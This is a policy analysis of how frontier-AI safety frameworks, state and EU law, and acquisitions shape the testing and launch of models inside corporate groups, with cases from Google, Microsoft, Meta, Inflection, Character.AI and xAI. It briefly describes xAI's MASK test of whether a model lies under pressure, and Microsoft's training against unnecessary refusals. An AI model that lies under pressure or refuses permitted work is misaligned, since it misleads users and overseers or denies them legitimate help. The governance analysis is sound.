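The gap is widest for BoughtCo. Suppose its small model is nearly as good as LabCo's at planning a biological attack and has none of LabCo's refusals. In California and New York, BoughtCo or anyone else in the group could release it without testing for biological risk, unless a framework required the test. European rules partly close this gap. The computing threshold there only creates a presumption of systemic risk, and a model that matches the abilities of the most advanced models has systemic risk however much computing power its training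 used. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But these rules only help if someone discovers the model's abilities, which nobody was required to test for.

ProductCo's fine-tune leaves a smaller gap because LabCo tested the original model. But if ProductCo's training data contained unusual biology research, LabCo's results might be a poor guide to the fine-tuned model's risks. No state law in the table requires ProductCo to check whether those results still apply, even if someone at ParentCo has to approve the launch.

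### The case for and against compute cut-offs

A company can estimate its training computation with a fairly simple calculation before it starts, so it knows early whether a rule will apply. An official can check this without repeating a disputed safety test. Testing for biological or cyber risks takes experts and time, which small firms may lack. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, defended the one-third rule by saying that many European businesses modify existing models and should not be unduly burdened for small changes.

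A relative limit also adjusts for model size. Training a large model on a given amount of new text takes more computation than training a small one, so a fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the model. The European Commission gives this as its reason for using a fraction.

A limit based on computation can miss dangerous changes, because they may take very little. A training set like the one in the insecure-code experiment might contain two million tokens. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on that much text would take roughly 1.2×10^19 operations, about one 25-millionth of LabCo's original training run. Any fraction low enough to include that change would also include almost every other fine-tune. A relative limit also allows the most computation to people who modify the largest models, which are often the most dangerous. The Commission itself calls computation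 an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

Defenders of the one-third rule can argue that it exists to decide who takes on a provider's duties, and that the original provider remains responsible when a modification falls below the limit. That argument works if the original provider knows how its model was modified. A developer that publishes its weights may never find out, but a lab can ask a sister company to return the variant for testing, or ask the parent to require it. The burden on small businesses is also a weak reason to exempt a subsidiary of a group with $50 billion in revenue.

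Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that they may not keep pace with advances in training techniques. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risks and require more legislation. Officials can respond by changing the thresholds. California must review its definitions every year, as the National Law Review notes, and the European Commission can adjust the 10^25 threshold. But a threshold low enough to include BoughtCo's model would also include many models that pose no comparable danger.

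Tests of ability avoid that problem, but someone has to run a test to learn whether a test is necessary. Google's use of short, automated checks first is a sensible compromise, provided the checks also measure whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. A group could run them on every variant it plans to release, including distilled models and products with new tools, and keep the full assessment for those that show a material change. It could still require a full assessment for any fine-tune above a computing limit, even when the short checks found nothing.

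## Who decides a product launch when two sets of AI rules apply

Testing every variant of a model helps only if someone can hold back a product when the results are bad. At Google, Microsoft and Meta, two sets of rules affect that decision. Each company has general AI rules for everything it builds and a frontier framework for the few models that might contribute to a catastrophe.

### What each set of rules covers

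Google's general rules are its AI Principles, first published in 2018. In its Hiroshima process report, Google says they focus on AI work whose "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". More specific policies cover subjects such as child safety and self-harm.

Microsoft's general rules are in its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook from 2019 that the company recently rewrote. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), one chapter covers the AI that Microsoft develops, and a new one covers other companies' AI applications that it deploys. Some requirements always apply, while others apply only in certain scenarios, such as those involving frontier models, agents, or chatbots that users might become emotionally attached to.

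Meta requires a risk review for new launches across the company. Before a launch, it checks that the team has sufficiently reduced the risks and put its safeguards in place. The FTC's 2019 order requires the part of this review that covers the privacy risks of new products.

The general rules mostly concern how a product will affect its users, while the frameworks concern what a model could do by itself or help an attacker do. Suppose ProductCo turns LabCo's model into a companion app for teenagers. LabCo's biological tests don't measure whether lonely users will come to depend on the app. Company-wide reviewers might catch that problem, but they may be unable to judge whether an answer about virology is dangerous.

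### From model to product

Google reviews models separately from the applications built on them. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases". Applications go through central risk reviews and several other forums that specialise in them.

At Microsoft, the frontier review of a model ends with a written recommendation to senior executives. It must make the case that the model's risk is medium or low, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. If a model scores low or medium before any safeguards, Microsoft can deploy it under the general programme.

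Microsoft reviews products on a much larger scale. Employees answer a few factual questions about what they plan to release, and an automated system directs them to the relevant requirements. Microsoft reports that they submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases between July 2025 and June 2026. A separate programme covers "sensitive uses", meaning AI that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. It handled more than 450 cases over the same period, and nearly 30% of them involved systems built for particular customers.

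When the model review comes first, the product reviewers have to recognise when a product has changed the model's risks. Suppose ProductCo connects LabCo's approved model to a service that orders laboratory supplies. ProductCo's staff could answer every question on a launch form truthfully, and the product might still get only the usual privacy and content checks. Someone would have to know that LabCo had tested the model without such a tool, and send the product back for another model review.

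Microsoft tries to close this gap by including frontier models among the scenarios in its Standard, so that a team following the general rules faces the same requirements that the framework sets. This helps less when a Microsoft product uses an OpenAI model, because the framework mainly covers models Microsoft builds itself.

### When the rules conflict

In most conflicts the stricter rule applies, because a launch has to pass both reviews. Google DeepMind comes close to stating this. It lists only the safeguards needed for severe risks in its framework, and warns that other considerations may lead to stricter ones. The framework has no provision that lets the general rules weaken a safeguard.

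A launch decision is harder when two rules conflict. Reading customers' conversations can expose someone who is trying to build a weapon, but privacy rules and contracts limit what a company may read. Microsoft acknowledges this trade-off and promises to pursue its safety goals "in compliance with existing law and contractual agreements". A contract with a large customer could therefore restrict the monitoring Microsoft would otherwise use, unless Microsoft refused to sell on those terms.

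The companies also differ on whether large benefits can justify a large risk. Under Microsoft's framework they can't, because the recommendation must show both that the risk is medium or low and that the benefits outweigh it. Google can accept less security for a model's weights than it recommends if it decides that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

### Who can stop a launch

| | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
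|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the model | "The appropriate governance function", probably the lab's Launch Review forum in most cases | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | The Chief AI Officer, though one passage also allows the Director of Alignment and Risk to approve |
| Can safety staff stop a product team? | Perhaps, if it needs a new model; unclear if it uses an approved one | They advise, and executives decide | The director can demand more tests or safeguards, but works under the Chief AI Officer |
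| Can the chief executive overrule them? | Nothing in the framework prevents it | Nothing in the framework prevents it | Nothing in the framework prevents it |
| Wider oversight | A council of senior managers and Alphabet directors gives advice | Internal audit and the board | An internal governance team and the board |

Google's Launch Review forum appears to have real power over new models. Google now uses the word "approves" for the forum, which is stronger than its April 2025 description of a different body at the lab, the Responsibility and Safety Council, whose decisions "inform releases". If the forum can refuse a release, a product team elsewhere in Google can't ship a new model without the lab's consent. But much depends on whether the forum's members are safety researchers or executives under pressure to ship Gemini, and Google doesn't say which. A product team that adds tools to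 an approved model would normally deal with the application reviewers instead.

At Microsoft, safety staff can report unfavorable findings but can't veto a launch. They have some independence. Experts outside the model's development team decide whether to bring in qualified outsiders to test it, and a central team that works separately from the product teams attacks the highest-risk systems to find flaws. The final decision belongs to executive officers, whom the framework does not name, or to their delegates. The framework does not bar a delegate from working in the division that wants to launch.

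The Responsible AI Council oversees Microsoft's general programme. Brad Smith, the president, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, lead the council, and its members are vice presidents from every area of the business, including sales. Each of them is also accountable for their own group's compliance, according to Microsoft's Hiroshima process report. This gives the rules authority inside each division, but it also means the people overseeing the rules run the businesses that have to follow them.

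Meta's framework is inconsistent about who decides. One passage lets the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director of Alignment and Risk approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. The two passages fit together if the director can delay a release but only the Chief AI Officer can give final approval. The Chief AI Officer also supervises the director, so he could probably approve a model over the director's objection. Alexandr Wang took the job in 2025 when he joined Meta to lead its Superintelligence Labs, so the person approving a release has also been responsible for building the model. Meta is developing a reporting process that will send complaints about breaches of the framework to the Chief AI Officer, the director and a separate governance team.

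None of the three frameworks prevents the chief executive from overruling these people. Microsoft says adherence to its AI principles starts with its chief executive, Satya Nadella, so he may take part in approvals himself. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so even the board has limited power over him.

California's SB 53 makes it riskier for a chief executive to override a safety framework, because a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes. If Mark Zuckerberg launched a frontier model without the Chief AI Officer's approval, Meta would arguably be breaking a written rule. But he could press the Chief AI Officer to approve the launch, or appoint someone who would. A breach would be harder to prove at Google, since Sundar Pichai could claim to be the "appropriate governance function" in its framework.

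### The Bing test in India

In June 2024 the New York Times reported claims by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, about a test of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India. He said the test began in 2022 and that some OpenAI staff believed it used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. He also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely.

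Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had run small tests using an early version of GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand.

The central claim is therefore no longer disputed, although Kokotajlo's account of the board's reaction rests mainly on his word. Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI rather than its parent, but the same thing could happen between two companies in a group. A safety board can't refuse a launch that nobody submits to it, and a product team may not consider a small test in one country a launch.

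Meta's current framework deals with this situation most directly, because it promises a preliminary assessment before some limited tests on product users. Google's exception for small, private releases applies only if its governance function accepts the risk. Microsoft's framework would probably not apply to a repeat of the Bing test, because OpenAI built the model. The general rules would have to cover it instead.

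### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card on 25 March 2025. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, and critics complained that it had too little detail to show what the company had tested.

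That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing the model without publishing its safety information. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, some by outside testers.

Google's answer was mainly about whether it had tested the model, while the legislators objected that nobody outside the company could check. Google could have tested before the release and published afterwards while still giving the lab's safety staff a working veto, so the case is not evidence that a product team overruled them. It does show how much the name of a release can matter, because Google treated the word "experimental" as a reason to publish later even though the public could already use the model.

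That would be riskier today, because SB 53 requires a report by the time of release. Google could try to rely on the law's exception for evaluating a model, but the argument would be weak for a product open to the public.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018 after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The Principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Google (2025) said the revised Principles emphasise "bold innovation, responsible development, and collaborative progress".

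Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the change in a blog post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Human Rights Watch objected that Google was abandoning limits it had set for itself.

Staff at the lab had used the old Principles to argue against particular contracts. Time reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind had signed a letter that May asking the company to end its work with military organisations, which they said conflicted with the Principles. Google said its work complied with the Principles. After February 2025, staff who objected to military contracts could no longer cite a company rule against weapons.

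The lab's own framework did not replace the pledge. Google published version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework on the same day it changed its AI Principles, and the current version is meant to support deployment "consistent with our AI Principles". Google DeepMind defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model's dangerous abilities to cause harm, and an army that buys Gemini under a lawful contract would probably not count as a threat actor.

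A change to a company-wide policy can therefore reach a lab without any change to the lab's framework. But Hassabis's part in announcing this one makes it a poor example of a parent imposing its will on a reluctant lab. (DeepMind's own earlier limits on military work date from its sale to Google.)

### One system for the group, or a separate one for the lab

A corporate group could put all its AI rules into a single system that includes rules for severe risks. Microsoft has moved some way toward this. Its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes a Standard that combines general requirements with stricter ones for particular cases, including systems with the most significant cyber capabilities.

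An integrated system makes it less likely that two sets of reviewers each assume the other has checked a product. It also has more authority over product teams, because a rule from ParentCo would apply to LabCo, ProductCo and BoughtCo.

This argument is stronger for agents. Microsoft argues that an agent's risks increasingly depend on how a product combines models, tools and permissions, which makes evaluating individual models less effective. A lab that tests only its own model could miss dangers that appear once a product team gives the model access to email, payments or a company's computer network.

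The main argument for a separate lab framework is expertise. Few people can judge whether a model's answers would help someone grow a pathogen, and they need access to the model while it is still in training. In a system that handles thousands of product reviews a year, a rare dangerous model might get the same attention as a routine update. A separate framework is also easier for outsiders to compare with those of other labs.

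A separate framework may also give safety decisions some protection from product pressure. That protection is limited because labs compete with each other too, and their leaders want people to use their models. At Meta, the executive responsible for the lab gives the final approval. A separate framework also offers little protection if a product team that already has the model can launch a test without asking, as Microsoft did in India.

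The weapons pledge shows a drawback of relying on company-wide rules, because senior management can remove a limit for every team with a single decision. But Google can also rewrite its frontier framework whenever it likes, so keeping the two documents separate offers little protection if senior management changes its mind.

A better arrangement would combine group-wide rules with a separate decision on severe risks. ParentCo could require written approval from a team of specialists before any company in the group launches a frontier model or a product based on one, including small public tests. The specialists would not report to the head of the lab or of a product division. Only ParentCo's board could reverse a refusal, and it would have to record its reasons.

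People who can refuse a launch but aren't responsible for revenue may refuse too often, and an appeal to the board would take time. A group could limit the delays by letting the specialists approve categories of low-risk changes in advance. ParentCo's chief executive would also lose the power to settle a disagreement privately, which may be one reason none of the three frameworks includes such a rule.

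## What happens to a lab's commitments when it is bought or its staff are hired away

Launch rules cover a company's own staff and products, so they can stop applying when someone buys a lab or hires its researchers. Such a deal can transfer four things: the legal entity, the staff, the model weights, and the know-how for running and improving the model. A voluntary commitment stays with the entity that made it, even if the staff, weights and know-how go to another company.

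| Type of deal | Legal entity | Staff and know-how | Weights | Who holds the old promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | Gets a new owner | Stay with the company | Stay with the company | The company, though its new owner can have it withdrawn |
| Asset purchase | Stays with its old owners | Often move to the buyer | Move to the buyer | The seller |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Stays with its old owners | Mostly move to the larger firm | Stay, but the larger firm may get a copy | The start-up |

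Suppose BoughtCo, while still independent, had promised to test every model for biological risk and then lost its engineers to LabCo. The engineers would now work under LabCo's framework. BoughtCo would still have its promise, but it could no longer build the models the promise covered.

### Inflection AI and Microsoft

Inflection AI was a start-up that built its own language models and a free chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and almost all of its staff, who numbered about 70 according to press reports. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI. The UK's merger regulator investigated, and the Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists four agreements that accompanied the hiring:

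- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
- Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection.
- Microsoft agreed to lend some of the hired staff back to Inflection as technical support for a transition period.

The authority removed the sums from the published decision. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* gives a total of $650 million, and press reports in 2024 attributed about $620 million of that to the licence. Inflection remained a separate company, kept Pi and ownership of its technology, and appointed Sean White as its new chief executive.

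Microsoft argued that hiring Inflection's staff was ordinary recruitment because each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, the deal did not depend on how many accepted, and Inflection could still develop and license its technology as it liked. The Competition and Markets Authority disagreed, because UK merger law defines an "enterprise" by its business activities, not by the legal entity that carries them out. A chatbot soon goes out of date without a skilled team to develop it, so the authority considered the team the core of the business. By taking that team together with a licence to what it had built, Microsoft got more than it could have by hiring the same number of people on the open market. The authority therefore treated the deal as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

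This finding settled only whether the authority could review the deal's effect on competition. It did not transfer Inflection's promises to Microsoft. American courts sometimes hold the buyer of a company's assets liable for the seller's debts if the sale was in effect a merger. But they usually expect the seller's owners to have become owners of the buyer, and the seller to have closed down. Inflection stayed in business, and a voluntary pledge is not a debt.

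Inflection, represented by Suleyman, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. It signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, two months after the deal and one day after announcing its new management team. By then, most of the people who had built its models were at Microsoft.

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, but METR's list of published frameworks has none from Inflection. However, Inflection may no longer make anything the commitments cover. It turned to selling AI to businesses after the deal, and White told TechCrunch in November 2024 that it had stopped competing to build the most advanced models.

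### The former Inflection team's new rules

Microsoft had also signed both sets of commitments, so the team moved from one signatory to another. If the team had joined a company that had signed no commitments, no public commitment would have covered its next model.

In June 2026, Suleyman's *Building a hill-climbing machine* announced seven models that Microsoft AI had developed in-house. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*, the division trained one of them, the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, from scratch without distilling any other company's model. It therefore counts as a first-party model under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers such models if frontier AI laws regulate them. Microsoft's general AI rules apply to it either way.

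Whether the framework covers MAI-Thinking-1 probably depends on European law. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them for each token, the small unit of text that a model processes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Microsoft AI would then have needed about 48 trillion tokens to reach the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Some developers have reported training on 30 to 40 trillion, so that is within reach. California's threshold of 10^26 would have taken about 480 trillion tokens, which is much less likely. (Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers, would add to the computation.)

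*Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes how Microsoft AI made the model safer by penalising both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals during reinforcement learning, weighting each by how much harm it could cause. The division could change these training methods for its next model without breaking a promise.

One could argue that commitments should follow a team whenever a regulator would call the deal a merger. As with merger rules, if the activity has moved, the rules for it should move too, or a company could escape its promises by changing its employees' contracts. But deciding whether a deal counts as a merger is slow and expensive. The Competition and Markets Authority needed internal documents from both companies and published its reasoning seven months after the deal. Microsoft also told the authority, with some justification, that hiring from competitors is part of a free labour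 market. A rule that attached promises to individual engineers would make it harder for staff at careful labs to find other jobs.

A start-up that still has something to sell can protect its commitments more simply, by making them a condition of the deal. Inflection, for example, could have licensed its technology on condition that Microsoft test any model built with it. Inflection could have enforced that condition like any other contract term, but a company that has lost its staff and needs the licence fee is in a poor position to negotiate one.

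### The conditions of DeepMind's sale

DeepMind's founders negotiated conditions when Google bought the company in January 2014. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported one of them at the time, the creation of an ethics board. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a later magazine article, the founders also secured agreement that DeepMind would operate as a separate entity from its parent. The article describes a confidential contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that would give the ethics board control over any human-level AI DeepMind created. Time reported in 2024 that Google had also promised not to use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes.

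Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. The Guardian repeatedly asked both companies who sat on the ethics board and got one answer on the record. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board and that its discussions were confidential because it was internal.

Whether these conditions hold also depends on who can enforce them. If Google agreed to them with DeepMind's legal entity, that company could in theory sue, but Google controls it and could tell it not to. The founders could sue only if they were parties to the agreement and had not since given up that right. Otherwise, their main leverage was the threat to leave, which was probably strongest in the first years after the sale.

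DeepMind later tried to get more independence from Google, but the negotiations failed, according to a 2021 Wall Street Journal report summarised in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

The military condition has since come into further doubt. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, recounts the resignation of the researcher Alex Turner, who said he had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The commentary presents this as what Hassabis's condition for the sale was meant to prevent. That may be right, but without the text of the agreement, outsiders can't tell whether Google broke it, renegotiated it or let it expire.

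### DeepMind Health and its patients' data

DeepMind made its promises about health data in public, so it is easier to trace what happened to them. It founded DeepMind Health in February 2016 to work with British hospitals. The unit's main product was Streams, an app that alerted doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury. To build the app, DeepMind processed the records of 1.6 million patients of the Royal Free hospital trust in London, and critics worried that Google would gain access to the records.

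A DeepMind spokeswoman answered them in 2017 by saying that patient data "has never been – and will never be – linked to Google products or services", according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*.

DeepMind had also set up a panel of independent reviewers to examine the unit's work. The reviewers did not have to sign confidentiality agreements, could commission outside experts at DeepMind's expense, and had only to produce an annual report. The panel's second report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018) set out twelve principles, on matters such as privacy, reasonable profit and avoiding monopoly, that went beyond what the law required. DeepMind agreed that the panel could judge it against these principles, and the panel planned to do so every year.

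That report came out in June 2018. On 13 November DeepMind (2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google, and said that patient data would remain under the hospitals' strict control. Research Professional News reported that the move ended the panel. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, members had already questioned their access to information, the weight of their recommendations and DeepMind's ability to stay independent of Google.

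People disagreed about whether DeepMind had broken a promise. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* quotes the legal scholar Julia Powles as saying that DeepMind had promised for two years never to connect people's health data with Google. Julian Huppert, the panel's former chair, replied that the hospitals still controlled the data and that this would not change.

Powles has the better argument about the public promise, because once Google ran Streams, the app that displayed the patients' data was a Google service, even if Google used the data for nothing else. Huppert was describing a different protection, the hospitals' contracts, which held up better. A Royal Free spokesperson told Digital Health that "nothing will change without our consent" (*Royal Free*, 2018).

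The hospitals had this power partly because their contracts were with DeepMind, a separate legal entity, so Google needed their agreement to take over. DeepMind later wrote that it had given them time to ask questions and decide whether to continue. Three continued, and Yeovil, a fourth hospital trust with a Streams contract, ended its arrangement. 9to5Google's *DeepMind health team officially joins Google Health* (2019) reported that the transfer became official on 18 September 2019. If DeepMind had been a division of Google from the start, the hospitals' contracts would already have been with Google, and Google could have moved the team without asking anyone.

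No such contract protected the review panel. DeepMind had created it voluntarily, and no hospital or patient had a right to insist that it continue. A lab that wants an oversight body to survive a reorganisation could name it in its customers' contracts, so that closing it would also require their consent.

### Character.AI and Google

Two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a conversational model called LaMDA and wanted to release it in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, according to the complaint in a later lawsuit. The two engineers left that November and founded Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk to chatbots that imitate fictional characters, celebrities and therapists.

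In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal for a non-exclusive licence to Character Technologies' model, and rehired the start-up's two founders and several key employees. Character Technologies kept the app. If the complaint is accurate, Google's policies constrained the engineers only while they worked at Google. The White House and Seoul commitments did not apply to Character Technologies either, because it had made none of them.

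Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had used the app heavily, died by suicide. She named Character Technologies, its two founders, Google LLC and Alphabet as defendants, though she later asked to drop Alphabet. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' attempts to have the case thrown out. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) allowed claims against Google to proceed on two theories specific to its role:

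- **Component maker:** A company that supplies a part can be liable if the part is defective and causes harm, or if the company substantially helps to build it into a product and this makes the product defective. It was not enough that Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had supplied the computing services without which the product could not exist.
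- **Aiding and abetting:** Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. Conway inferred possible knowledge from Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA. She also found that Google had tailored its cloud services to the start-up's needs, unlike an ordinary service that anyone can use.

Neither theory depended on the licence-and-hire deal, because Setzer died in February 2024, about five months before it. Garcia used the deal to argue separately that the Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders. She alleged that they had set up Character Technologies to get around Google's safety rules, then returned to Google and left "a shell of a company" behind. Conway gave her time to collect evidence on jurisdiction.

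Google denied the basis of both theories. It told Law360 that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it had not designed or managed any part of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The law professor Eric Goldman doubted the inference about Google's knowledge. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he pointed out that Conway could not yet consider what either company had done to fix LaMDA's problems after 2021. Evidence of such fixes might have defeated the claim later in the case.

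No court got that far. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI told several courts that they were finalising settlements with families in five cases (The Daily Record, *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits*, 2026). Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) described the agreement as one "in principle". Conway dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

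The trial judge therefore decided only whether the complaint could continue, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling. It still matters to a corporate group because neither theory depends on who promised what. If LabCo supplied ProductCo with a model it knew was defective and helped build it into a companion app, an injured user could try the same arguments against LabCo. The wording of LabCo's framework would be no defence, and LabCo's test results might be the best evidence of what it knew.

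### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for $12.9 billion, according to Fortune's *It's official* (2026). The site has more than 18 million users and over 3 million models. Many of the models run on chips from Nvidia's competitors, so users had reason to worry. Hugging Face had stressed the value of its neutrality and had turned down an investment from Nvidia months earlier, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will Remain an Open Platform*.

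Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised in a post on the company's website that Nvidia would keep Hugging Face open to models from every developer and support competing chips and cloud services. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, reassured unhappy users that they could "fork" its open-source code, meaning copy it and develop their own version.

| Promise | Who made it | Who could enforce it |
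|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face will stay open to every developer's models | Nvidia | The FTC, if the promise misled consumers; a merger regulator, if it made the promise a condition of approval |
| Nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use the site | Nvidia | The same |
| Anyone may copy the open-source code | Hugging Face and other contributors, in the code's licences | Any user can rely on the licence for code already released |
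| The service will work as agreed for paying customers | Hugging Face, in its contracts | Those customers, until the contracts end |

Huang made his promises on behalf of Nvidia, which will control Hugging Face once the purchase is complete. They are more useful than the same promises from Hugging Face, which its new owner could reverse. But the post is not a contract with users, and if the FTC called it deceptive, Nvidia could answer that it meant what it wrote and later changed its plans.

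A merger regulator could give a lab's promises much more force by making them conditions of approval. The European Commission approved Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker company Fitbit on the condition that Google keep European users' health data out of its advertising for ten years, with an independent trustee monitoring compliance. The patients whose data DeepMind handled never had a guarantee like that. In 2020, China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox on terms that included fair treatment of customers. In 2025, the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated antitrust law in connection with those terms.

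SiliconANGLE argues that the possibility of a fork is a stronger check than any promise, because Nvidia paid for trust and reach that it would lose if it favoured its own chips. This is convincing for the software libraries, which competitors could copy and maintain, but weaker for the site as a whole. A fork would start without the site's 18 million users, and a small bias, such as slower support for competing chips, might never push enough of them to leave.

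None of the promises in the table is about dangerous models. Huang wrote that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation on the platform, but he did not commit to any particular test. Nvidia has published a safety framework and signed the September 2023 White House commitments. Hugging Face appears on neither the White House lists nor the Seoul list. Nvidia's framework is for models that Nvidia develops, so extending it to Hugging Face would not cover the millions of models that other people upload. California's law wouldn't make Nvidia responsible for those models either, because Nvidia would be hosting them, not training them. To cover them, Nvidia would have to write rules for Hugging Face as a distributor, such as requiring safety test results before it hosts a frontier model. Some users would see that as a breach of the promise to keep the platform open.

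## Grok inside xAI, X and SpaceX

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, took over the social network X in March 2025 and became part of the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX then bought the coding start-up Cursor that August. Over the same period, xAI published three versions of its safety framework, all concerning Grok, a family of models that people can use in a separate app or on X.

### From start-up to SpaceX subsidiary

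Musk founded xAI in March 2023 as a public-benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The company had dropped that status by May 2024, according to Quartz.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock-market listing, gives the dates of the two mergers. xAI acquired X Holdings Corp., the owner of X, on 28 March 2025. SpaceX acquired X.AI Holdings Corp., which by then owned both the AI business and X, on 2 February 2026. SpaceX describes both as transactions between companies under common control, because Musk controlled all of them.

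The parties to SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) are SpaceX, X.AI Holdings Corp. and two shell companies that SpaceX owned. In a merger of this kind, the target combines with a shell rather than with the buyer. xAI's contracts, debts, lawsuits and promises therefore remained in a SpaceX subsidiary, now X.AI Holdings LLC.

SpaceX later renamed the business SpaceXAI. Wikipedia's *SpaceXAI* dates the new division to 6 May 2026, while SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) dates the renaming to July. "Division" probably describes how SpaceX manages the business, because its June filing still treats xAI as a limited liability company with subsidiaries. If SpaceX merged xAI into itself, it would become Grok's developer and owe a developer's legal duties directly.

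Cursor makes a code editor with AI built in. In July 2026 SpaceXAI and Cursor, its "soon-to-be subsidiary", jointly introduced Grok 4.5, as Peers reported in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August, two days after the release of Grok 4.6, according to the newsletter The Signal. Cursor's team announced that it would join SpaceXAI.

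### Three versions of the framework

xAI (2025) published its *Risk Management Framework* in August 2025, six months after an early draft. xAI (2025) replaced it on 30 December with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, two days before California's SB 53 took effect. The current text, from xAI (2026), has the same title.

| | 20 August 2025 | 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
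| Company named | "xAI" | "xAI" | "xAI LLC" |
| Main risks | Malicious use and loss of control | The same, including catastrophic risk as California defines it | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Limits for release | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions; dishonest less than half the time on one test | The same | Risk must be "acceptable"; no figures |
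| Role of X | Public testing and monitoring | The same | A source of incident reports |

For the first limit, xAI worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to write a set of biology and chemistry questions, some harmless and some restricted. The dishonesty test, MASK, compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

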